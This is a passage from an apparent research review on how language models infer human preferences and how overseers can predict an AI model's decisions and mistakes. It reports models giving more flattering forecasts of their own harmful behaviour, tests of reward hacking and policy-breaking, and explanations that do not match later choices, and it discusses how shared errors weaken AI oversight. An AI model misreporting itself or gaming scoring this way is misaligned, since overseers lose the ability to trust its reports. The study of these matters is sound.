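A separate test avoids this problem. Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma to rate each of the customer's preferences from 1 to 5, then used a formula to find the flight that best fitted the ratings. This raised accuracy to 48%, so Gemma's ratings captured some of what the customer wanted, but Gemma used that information poorly when choosing flights itself. After 30 rounds the figure was 43%, so more evidence had not improved the ratings. Gemma also did no better when the customer's choices were more informative. These results are better evidence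 of a failure to learn than the flat score.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The Bayesian reference started by treating every kind of customer as equally likely, which matched how the researchers had generated them. Real customers' preferences are not so evenly distributed. Google Research's summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, reports that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. A model that assumes this starts at a disadvantage when half of the customers who care about price prefer to pay more.

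The evidence partly supports this objection. When Qiu and colleagues kept only the simulated customers whose preferences matched those reported by real people, Gemma's accuracy rose to about 60%. Gemma was also less accurate for customers whose preferences were further from its prior expectations. Much of the gap between Gemma and the reference therefore comes from their different priors.

A poor prior explains a low score in the first round but not the failure to improve. Simulated customers never make mistakes, so a single choice that contradicts a set of preferences should rule that set out, however plausible it seemed. A predictor whose prior favors thrifty customers has more to learn from a customer who likes expensive flights, so it should improve more than the reference. People presumably share the ordinary expectations about flights, and their accuracy rose by eight points. A predictor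 that allowed for frequent careless choices could reasonably learn slowly, but even then 30 rounds should have been enough.

The researchers also recruited 500 people as customers. Each stated their preferences and then chose a flight in each of five rounds. The untrained models predicted what a typical traveller would choose, which worked well from the start because most people wanted cheap flights, but again the models did not improve.

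Untrained models did improve in a different task, a simulated web shop where a customer might want a machine-washable shirt. Over five rounds, Gemma's accuracy rose from 46% to 54% and Llama's from 50% to 59%. A requirement that appears word for word in a product description may be easier to pick up than a trade-off between four numbers.

### Learning from educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the open models on conversations between customers and an assistant. In what they call oracle teaching, the assistant always recommended the right flight. In Bayesian teaching, it recommended the Bayesian reference's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Both methods used ten conversations for each of the 624 customers.

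The guesses were the better teacher. The table shows Gemma's accuracy after five rounds. It had no further training for hotels or web shopping.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same order on all three tasks, although the two kinds of training were only three points apart for Qwen on web shopping. Training Gemma directly on web shopping gave 84%.

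Training a model on the Bayesian guesses works better than training it on the right answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. A likely reason is that the Bayesian guess always follows from what the model can see, so the model can learn how to get from the customer's choices to the guess. In the first round, before the customer has chosen anything, nobody could infer the right answer, so a model trained on it has to produce an answer that the conversation doesn't support.

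Qiu and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. The first was that errors in the training data helped by keeping Gemma from memorising it, but Gemma reached only 45% when they replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones. The second was that the uniform prior helped because it matched the simulated customers. To test this, they trained Gemma on guesses from a reference that started with Gemma's own expectations, and on guesses from one that started with the opposite expectations. These versions reached 71% and 66%. The matching prior added five to ten points, but even with the worst prior, Gemma did far better than before this training.

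Training covered all 624 kinds of customer, so the flight test had new flights but no new preferences. Hotels are a somewhat harder test, and web shopping is a much harder one because it has no fixed list of weights to memorise. The models' improvement on web shopping suggests that they learned something general about adapting to a customer.

### What the training changed inside the model

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) measured how often the same trained versions of Gemma agreed with the Bayesian reference, rather than how accurate they were. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed 84% of the time, and the version trained on correct answers agreed 69% of the time.

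They then trained probes, simple statistical models that read a quantity from a model's internal state. The probes recovered the reference's beliefs about the customer from both trained versions, though more accurately from the one trained on guesses, and recovered almost nothing from untrained Gemma.

To test whether Gemma used these beliefs, the researchers partly replaced its internal state with an average state from conversations in which the customer clearly liked or disliked some feature. If Gemma used its beliefs, its recommendation should change when the reference's would and otherwise stay the same. This happened 77% of the time for the version trained on guesses and 52% of the time, close to chance, for the version trained on correct answers.

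In another test, the researchers took the beliefs that the probes had found and calculated the best flight from them with the reference's formula.

| Training | Agreement of the model's own choices | Agreement of choices calculated from its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 69% | 78% |

The model trained on correct answers therefore represented more about the customer than it used. The other model lost very little between its beliefs and its recommendations, so Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that it is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow. That conclusion depends on how well the probes work. If the probes missed part of what this model represented, its beliefs were better than 86% suggests, and it left more of them unused than the table shows.

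The researchers also found no single place where Gemma stored its beliefs. Changing one position in one layer had no effect on the recommendation, and they had to alter eight layers at 33 positions to change it. Agreement fell to 56% when they restricted attention so that the model could only update its beliefs round by round, and to 68% when it could only gather all the evidence at once. Gemma seems closer to the second method, which fits the earlier coin-flip finding that models appeared to work out a new estimate from the text each time.

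### The flight task on newer models

Small models from 2026 still do poorly without training. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on the flight task, with up to 25 interactions per customer.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with written hypotheses | Trained, with written hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 40.9% | 47.9% | 62.3% |
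| Qwen3.5-4B | 40.3% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 46.8% | 76.0% |

The model writes hypotheses about what the customer wants, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises them as it sees more choices. It is trained to match the answers of a teacher, which is a second copy of the same model that also sees the customer's next message.

Training accounts for most of the gain. Models trained the same way on the raw history, without hypotheses, scored within two points of the last column. Better hypotheses did help untrained models, which scored between 48.8% and 55.1% when Hwang and colleagues gave them the hypotheses that the trained versions had written. So the untrained models had trouble both working out what the customer wanted and using a good description of it.

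None of these models has more than nine billion weights, so the results are a poor guide to the largest reasoning models of 2026. Qiu and colleagues left open whether models trained to reason in words would benefit from Bayesian teaching.

### How rational the predictor thinks people are

Real people do not always take the option they like best. Psychologists often use a forward model that allows for this, in which better options are only more likely:

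P(option) = exp(utility of the option) / the sum of exp(utility) over all the options

A person choosing between two options takes the better one 73% of the time if it is worth one unit more, and 95% of the time if it is worth three units more. A predictor that assumes people make fewer mistakes than they do will treat each choice as stronger evidence of what the person wants than it is.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that models expect people to choose between gambles more rationally than they do. Suppose someone can have $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble has the higher expected value, at $50, but many people would take the $40. The researchers asked five models from 2024 what a person would choose in 9,831 such problems, each of which at least 15 people had answered.

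When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The error rates in the paper imply that GPT-4o predicted the higher-value option in about 97% of problems, while people favoured it in about 74%. Without reasoning, the models' predictions followed expected value much less closely, but most were no better at matching people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people do.

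The same study tested inverse planning. In each of 47 cases, someone chose one group of sweets over others, and the model had to judge how strongly the choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet alone when two others were on offer together is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking of the cases correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, so that people were choosing the least bad option, the correlation was 0.87.

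People also expect others to be more rational than they really are, so the models matched human judgement here but made the same mistake. A theory of mind test that scores a model by its agreement with people can therefore show that the model interprets choices as people do, but that interpretation may still be wrong.

The Bayesian reference in the flight task makes the strictest assumption of all, since it expects no mistakes. The 500 real customers chose in line with their stated preferences only about 60% of the time. If each choice has an independent 60% chance of fitting, all five will fit only 8% of the time. For most people, then, the reference would rule out the preferences they had stated. This may be why the models trained on its guesses predicted real customers better than the reference itself did. (The choices may not be at fault, since people can also be wrong about what they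 want.)

An assistant could also ask the user what they want. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested four fairly small models by having them question a simulated user, for example about restaurants in Mumbai when the user avoids spicy food. Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. One model first asked about regional cuisines and festivals, and only later about dietary restrictions.

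### Leaving the updating to Bayes' theorem

Language models contain a lot of information about what people might want, but they are unreliable at revising their estimates. Ordinary software can do the revising, so Gelpí and colleagues built a hybrid system. A language model proposes hypotheses about a person's preferences and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. A program then applies Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each hypothesis.

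The main test used a simulated diner who moves between rooms towards one of three restaurants. The diner walks past an open Chinese restaurant to a room with a view of the Japanese one, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that this diner likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Out of 20 hypotheses, the hybrid gave this one a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o, which also supplied the hybrid's estimates, gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when instructed in a single prompt to carry out all the steps itself. Two other prompting methods gave increasing probability to a preference for Chinese food, which is what someone would conclude from the last action alone.

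When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner still went back, the hybrid's probability for the same hypothesis fell to 0.3%. Its estimate therefore depended on what the diner could see and when.

Gelpí and colleagues repeated the test with ten different routes and seven language models. The hybrid's conclusions correlated significantly with those of an exact Bayesian calculation for all seven models, and the correlation reached 0.94 with GPT-4o. The correlation was significant for only three models when the language model had to apply Bayes' theorem itself, and for none when it was asked directly.

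On a set of questions about people searching for objects in an apartment, the hybrid raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.0% to 67.5%, compared with 74.0% for people. Accuracy rose from 2.7% to 80.4% on questions where the person had updated a belief, but only from 42.7% to 46.6% where the person had a false belief. Better arithmetic cannot fix a wrong estimate of what someone with a false belief would do. *Where and What* (2026) uses the same kind of inference in a recommender system, with a language model simulating how a user would behave if they wanted a given item.

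Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, gave the language model a smaller role. It generates a prior once, before the person has chosen anything. The prior consists of trade-offs, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30, a train that takes an hour longer has to be more than 30 francs cheaper to be worth taking. The program converts these trade-offs into weights and updates them after each choice with Bayes' theorem, using the forward model that allows for mistakes.

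The researchers compared this with ordinary in-context learning, in which the same model, Qwen3-32B, predicted the next choice directly. They used seven datasets of real people's choices, with 100 test users from each. The table gives accuracy when the model had only facts such as a user's age and income, and none of the user's choices. The last column gives the accuracy of a statistical model trained on many other people's choices on the same task.

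| Choices | Language model predicts directly | Stated prior with a choice model | Prior from other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| London journeys | 44.1% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Swiss intercity travel | 56.7% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| Credit cards | 56.1% | 62.7% | 74.5% |
| Cars, United States | 47.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 41.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 49.4% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
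| Beer | 48.3% | 48.2% | 54.0% |

The advantage over direct prediction was statistically significant only for London journeys and credit cards. It cannot come from better updating, because the model had no evidence to update on. The same model could state useful trade-offs but did not apply them well when predicting directly. Gemma also applied its trade-offs poorly when predicting flight choices.

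The results after the first choices are more informative about learning. On four of the datasets, in-context learning fell further behind as choices accumulated, by up to 17 points. On the other three, it started lower than the Bayesian method but improved about as fast. So the model could learn from a person's choices in some domains, though Arcanjo and colleagues never found it significantly better than the hybrid. They had turned off the model's reasoning mode. A reasoning model might narrow the gap, since models that could write out their reasoning in the coin-flip experiments weighed old and new evidence almost correctly.

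The language model also estimated its own uncertainty poorly. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each trade-off, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the program could learn from new choices at a reasonable rate. They eventually used a fixed amount of uncertainty for every user. They also measured the value of the stated prior as the number of other people a company would need to survey to do equally well. That number was between about 6 and 40 on a measure that penalises misplaced confidence. On accuracy alone, it was no more than about six, except for beer, where it was about 65. Most of that value came from the model's general knowledge about people, since on most datasets it did almost as well without any facts about the individual.

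## Predicting the decisions of another AI model

A person or AI system overseeing an AI model needs some idea of where the model will go wrong. General knowledge about people helped predict which train a traveller would choose. Knowing the right answers helps even more in predicting a capable AI model, because such a model is usually right, but it doesn't help predict when the model will be wrong.

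Suppose a company uses a model to decide which of 1,000 complaints need a reply from a person, and the model gets 950 right. One predictor works out the right decision for each complaint and predicts that the model will make it. Another has studied how the model tends to decide. It correctly predicts 30 of the 50 mistakes, but also predicts 40 that the model doesn't make.

| Predictor | Agreement on all 1,000 complaints | Mistakes foreseen | Score if half the test cases are mistakes |
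|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right decision | 95% | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| Has studied the model | 94% | 30 of 50 | 78% |

The first predictor agrees with the model slightly more often, yet it is useless for deciding which complaints to check.

### How simulatability tests work

Researchers who study explanations of AI models face the same problem. They often judge an explanation by simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a system's outputs on new inputs after studying it. Human volunteers are expensive, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models as the predictors. Their test has three phases:

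1. The predictor reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a general explanation of the target.
2. It sees 20 texts with the target's classifications, sometimes with an explanation of each one.
3. It predicts how the target classified 20 new texts. It gets no explanations here, because they would give away the answers.

The targets were text classifiers, such as one that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. For each test, the researchers picked 20 texts the target had classified correctly and 20 it had misclassified, then divided the 40 at random between the second and third phases. The explanations listed concepts the researchers had extracted from the target's internal activity. Each concept had a few words describing it, such as "attorney", "lawyers" and "counsel", and a symbol showing how strongly it counted for or against a class.

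When the classes had their real names, the explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts itself without using the explanations.

### Answering the question instead of predicting the model

Poché and colleagues followed up on this suspicion in 2026 with six datasets and four newer predictors of at most 15 billion weights each. They also tried two other kinds of explanation: attributions, which score how much each word contributed to a decision, and rationales, which justify the decision in ordinary sentences.

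Predictors could score above 0.7 on several datasets from the task description and class names alone, and examples and explanations added little. For three of the four predictors, average scores were around 0.64 to 0.68 with every kind of prompt, and concept-based explanations generally added one to three points. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with explanations. Any two kinds of prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time, even when one had no examples.

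The quality of an explanation did not seem to matter much either. One target had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method's main concept for "dentist" included the words "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another method's main concept was "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted as evidence against that label. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.712 with both methods.

The clearest case was a set of film reviews. Given only the class names, all four predictors matched the true label more than 90% of the time. With any prompt, they matched the target model's decisions only about half the time, which is what a predictor would score by judging the reviews itself, and they predicted very few of the target's mistakes.

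These results show that the predictors were mostly doing the task themselves. They are weaker evidence that the predictors could not model the target, partly because the standard prompt told them to assign a class to each text, called the target's decisions "labels", and never mentioned another model. Another prompt told Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce a classifier's output even where its own answer would differ, and this generally lowered its scores. That instruction doesn't reveal which answers differ, and a predictor loses a match if it switches to a wrong answer where the classifier gave the right one.

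The examples also made prediction harder because they included so many of the target's mistakes. If half of a target's labels are wrong in a two-class task, they look just like random labels. The ideal predictor of film reviews described earlier still favoured the ordinary meaning, at 51%, after seeing 16 random labels. To do better, a predictor would have to find a pattern in the mistakes, such as a tendency to misread sarcasm, and 20 examples may not be enough to show one. The study has no Bayesian reference to show how much the predictors could have learned. Including many mistakes is sensible when scoring a predictor, but including as many in the examples makes a target that is usually right look less accurate than it is.

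Explanations helped most with texts that were hard to classify, such as comments that might express anger, annoyance or neither. The predictors did worse on these texts when they relied on their own judgement, so information about the target could improve their predictions more.

### Hiding the class names

Both studies also replaced the class names with arbitrary labels such as "Class_0", so that predictors couldn't just classify the texts themselves. In ConSim, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's scores under these conditions, so it seemed to be learning something about the target from them.

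The 2026 study also found that explanations can raise the score by revealing hidden class names. Poché and colleagues made up an empty explanation that only names the class, giving the concept "surgeon" as the reason for "surgeon". It changed the average score by only 0.002 when the real class names were visible. When the names were hidden, it revealed that "Class_0" meant surgeon, so the predictor could go back to classifying the texts itself. The empty explanation then beat every genuine method, scoring on average 0.022 higher than a leading one and 0.138 higher than no explanation.

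Removing class names from the explanations would not fully solve this problem, because a concept described as "teeth" also reveals which label means dentist. Hiding the names mainly tests whether a predictor can work out what each label means. A predictor could pass by learning that a loan officer writes "Class_1" for "approved", without learning that she bases her decisions only on applicants' addresses.

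### Mistakes that models share

A score of 0.7 without any examples shows that the predictor and the target make some of the same mistakes. Suppose the target got 50 of 100 texts right and 50 wrong. If the predictor matched the target on 70 texts, at most 50 of those are texts the target got right, so the two made the same mistake on at least 20.

The two models may make the same mistakes because of the data rather than because they share flaws. Some texts are ambiguous, and some datasets contain wrong labels, so two sensible readers can agree and both be marked wrong. The targets in this study were specialised classifiers, quite unlike the language models that predicted them, so difficult texts are a likely cause of many shared mistakes.

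Language models do share mistakes, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models that were more accurate, came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

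In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison overstates the models' shared flaws, because even perfect forecasters have correlated errors. If two of them correctly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by the same amount.

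Shared mistakes raise an overseer's score without making it a better overseer. In the example with 100 texts, suppose the overseer predicts the target's answers by working out its own, and matches 50 right answers and 20 mistakes, for a score of 70%. It treats those 20 mistakes as correct, so it won't flag them before or after the target answers. It failed to predict the other 30 mistakes, but could catch them afterwards by comparing the target's answers with its own.

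### Predicting an unfamiliar negotiator

AI agents that bargain with one another are more complicated targets than text classifiers. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examines 91 agents from a student competition. All ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or a lighter version of it, but 34 teams had added their own prompts, control programs and fixed rules. In the bargaining game, two agents divided a sum of money over several rounds. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of one item.

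The predictor could use up to 16 of the target's past games. It had to predict whether the target would accept the current offer and, in a separate test, what the target would offer next. These predictions had to match a particular agent's decisions, whereas a simulated opponent can help an agent choose a message even if it isn't very accurate.

The researchers compared two approaches. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the current game and past games in its prompt and made a prediction. The second used TabPFN, the transformer from the regression experiments that was trained on artificial datasets. TabPFN received each decision as a row of numbers that described the offers, the round and the conversation. Some of these numbers came from a small language model, with one to three billion weights, that read the current game. The researchers used this model's internal state and discarded its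 answer.

Predictions of acceptance were scored by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen offer the target accepted received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen offer it rejected. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 16 past games, Gemini trailed the best version of TabPFN by 0.061 in bargaining (0.770 against 0.831) and by 0.067 in negotiation.

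TabPFN also saw up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other agents, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from the target's games. The negotiation results show how much difference the other agents' decisions made.

| Past games of the target | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted directly | TabPFN with a small model's internal state | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.808 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.825 | 14 |
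| 4 | 0.684 | 0.833 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.713 | 0.833 | 12 |
| 16 | 0.785 | 0.852 | 7 |

Without past games, Gemini did no better than chance. Adding 16 games to its prompt raised its AUC by 30 points, compared with 4 for TabPFN, which had already learned from other agents how such negotiations usually go. Gemini's AUC was still lower than TabPFN's in this game.

Gemini may have learned more about the game than about the agent. At each stage of the competition, the agents played only a few versions of the negotiation, so past games would show which prices usually led to a deal, whoever was playing. Giving Gemini another agent's games from the same stage would have helped to separate the two. TabPFN's AUC fell by five points in bargaining but only one in negotiation when the researchers removed the marker that showed which decisions were the target's. The agent's individual traits therefore seem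 to have mattered much more in bargaining.

Gemini was much worse at predicting the size of an offer. In bargaining, its median R² after 16 games was −0.3, which is worse than always guessing the average of the target's actual offers. This is weaker evidence of poor prediction than it seems, because that average could not have been known in advance and the standard error was 0.27. TabPFN still reached 0.68. In negotiation, Gemini reached 0.51 and TabPFN about 0.86.

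The researchers turned off Gemini's reasoning for the main experiment but turned it on in a pilot with five agents for each game. After 16 past games, reasoning raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.81 in bargaining but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.64 in negotiation. Running the whole experiment with reasoning would have cost an estimated $235, so a full test of its effect would be cheap.

The small language models inside the TabPFN system were poor predictors by themselves. For example, Gemma 2 2B's own answers had an AUC of 0.55 in bargaining and 0.40 in negotiation. Adding those answers to the numbers describing the game raised TabPFN's AUC in bargaining from 0.756 to 0.767, while adding Gemma's internal state raised it to 0.793. In the flight experiments, too, a model's internal state contained more information about the customer than its recommendations showed. TabPFN, however, learned to read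 Gemma's internal state from thousands of labelled decisions.

### What a model's explanations add

An overseer can also ask the target to explain its answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help predict a target's behavior, using 18 target models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A target might read a patient's profile, judge whether the patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient whose profile differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it. They saw the target's first answer both times, so they always had one demonstration.

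The researchers measured the gain as a share of the greatest possible gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the 18 targets, explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which reduced the number of wrong predictions by 11% to 37%. For example, raising accuracy from 75% to 82% would cut the error rate from 25% to 18%, a reduction of 28%.

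Some of this benefit comes from having any plausible explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The targets' own explanations helped more in all five model families, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The replacements kept 88% to 95% of the benefit, depending on the family.

The explanations were also sometimes badly wrong. For 5% to 15% of them, depending on the target, all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men again, although its explanation implied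 that it would stay on course.

Randomness in the target's answers caused some of the wrong predictions. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the target's most likely answer to every question could have achieved only 78% of the possible gain. The actual figure was 36%, so better explanations could still have raised it substantially.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found larger gains on altered yes-or-no questions, such as one asking whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car where the original said "car". Explanations raised accuracy by about 0.30 for a weaker predictor and 0.15 for a stronger one, and also helped human participants. However, predictors could apparently decline to guess, and on one type of question the weaker one scored 0.405 without explanations, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Some of its gain may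 therefore have come from answering more often. Hong and Roth also describe a common error called anchoring, in which a predictor repeats the target's first answer even though the question has changed.

### Asking a model about itself

Explaining one decision is easier for a model than describing its behaviour in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, gave 12 model configurations nine tests of behaviour, each with many conditions. In one test, the conditions were school and university subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when someone objected. They compared several ways of predicting which conditions would produce more of the behaviour, using a correlation where 1 means the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour and 0 means they were uninformative.

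| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The target's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The target's forecast after reading its own past results | 0.19 |
| Another model's forecast after reading the same results | 0.28 |
| The target's forecast after reading the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same forecast about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
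| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The targets' accounts of themselves were almost useless for predicting their decisions. Seeing the test questions helped, but the targets did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their answers also fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as their own. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. On questions about harmful behaviour, its forecasts for itself were 9 to 15 percentage points lower than its forecasts for a generic agent.

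The best predictor in the table used no information about the target model. Like a predictor that solves the task itself, it relies on the target behaving like other models. Its correlation was 0.89 in a test of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) because the models behaved similarly there. It was −0.09 in a test of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, where the models differed more. The best method on that test reached only 0.24.

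Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage from self-knowledge, while Blandfort and Pawar found almost none. The two results are compatible because Mayne and colleagues asked about a decision the model had just made, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model behaves in a certain way across many situations. A model can have some access to what influenced one answer without having any record of how often it does something.

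*Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (2025) uses a model's statements about itself as data, without assuming they are true. After a model had answered a question, Sam, Finzi and Kolter asked it about 50 follow-up questions, such as whether it thought its answer was correct. They recorded the probability of each "yes", then trained a simple statistical model on these probabilities to predict whether the original answer was right. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the AUC was between 0.73 and 0.77 on mathematics problems and between 0.68 and 0.79 on programming problems. The models' stated confidence in their answers gave an AUC of at most 0.55.

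This approach predicts whether the target has made a mistake, so a predictor gets no credit for knowing that the target is usually right. It does not predict what the mistake is. The statistical model also had to train on answers already marked as right or wrong, and such answers are scarce for the tasks where people most need help with oversight. Both language models are old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

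### What follows for oversight

Testers should score an overseer separately on cases where the target answers incorrectly. If nobody knows the right answers, they can first ask the overseer for its own answers, then score its predictions only where the target answered differently. An overseer that assumes the target will answer as it would will score zero on these cases, however often the two agree elsewhere.

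That test can't reveal the mistakes an overseer shares with its target. Adding a second overseer helps only if it makes different mistakes, and a more capable overseer may share more of them with a capable target. Finding shared mistakes requires evidence from outside both models, such as a calculation, an experiment or the eventual outcome.

Explanations are useful because they improve predictions on average. But with an average gain of a few points, predictions can still be wrong in the cases that matter most, and the gain was smallest, at 6%, on moral dilemmas. The target models also had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would still help if a model did. An overseer should give even less weight to a model's assurance that it would never do something, because models predicted their own behaviour poorly and too favourably.

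Records of what a model has done are better evidence, especially when combined with records of many other models. However, they can't reveal a kind of failure that has not yet occurred, as the rare behaviour of the industrial controllers showed. Records of other models can fill some of these gaps, but only to the extent that the target model behaves like them.

This evidence may underestimate the best systems of 2026. The predictors that ignored explanations were small and did not use reasoning, and the main negotiation experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. A stronger test, which none of these studies of AI targets ran, would give a current reasoning model a target with a known, unusual rule and enough examples to identify it, then score only the cases where the rule and the expected answer differ.
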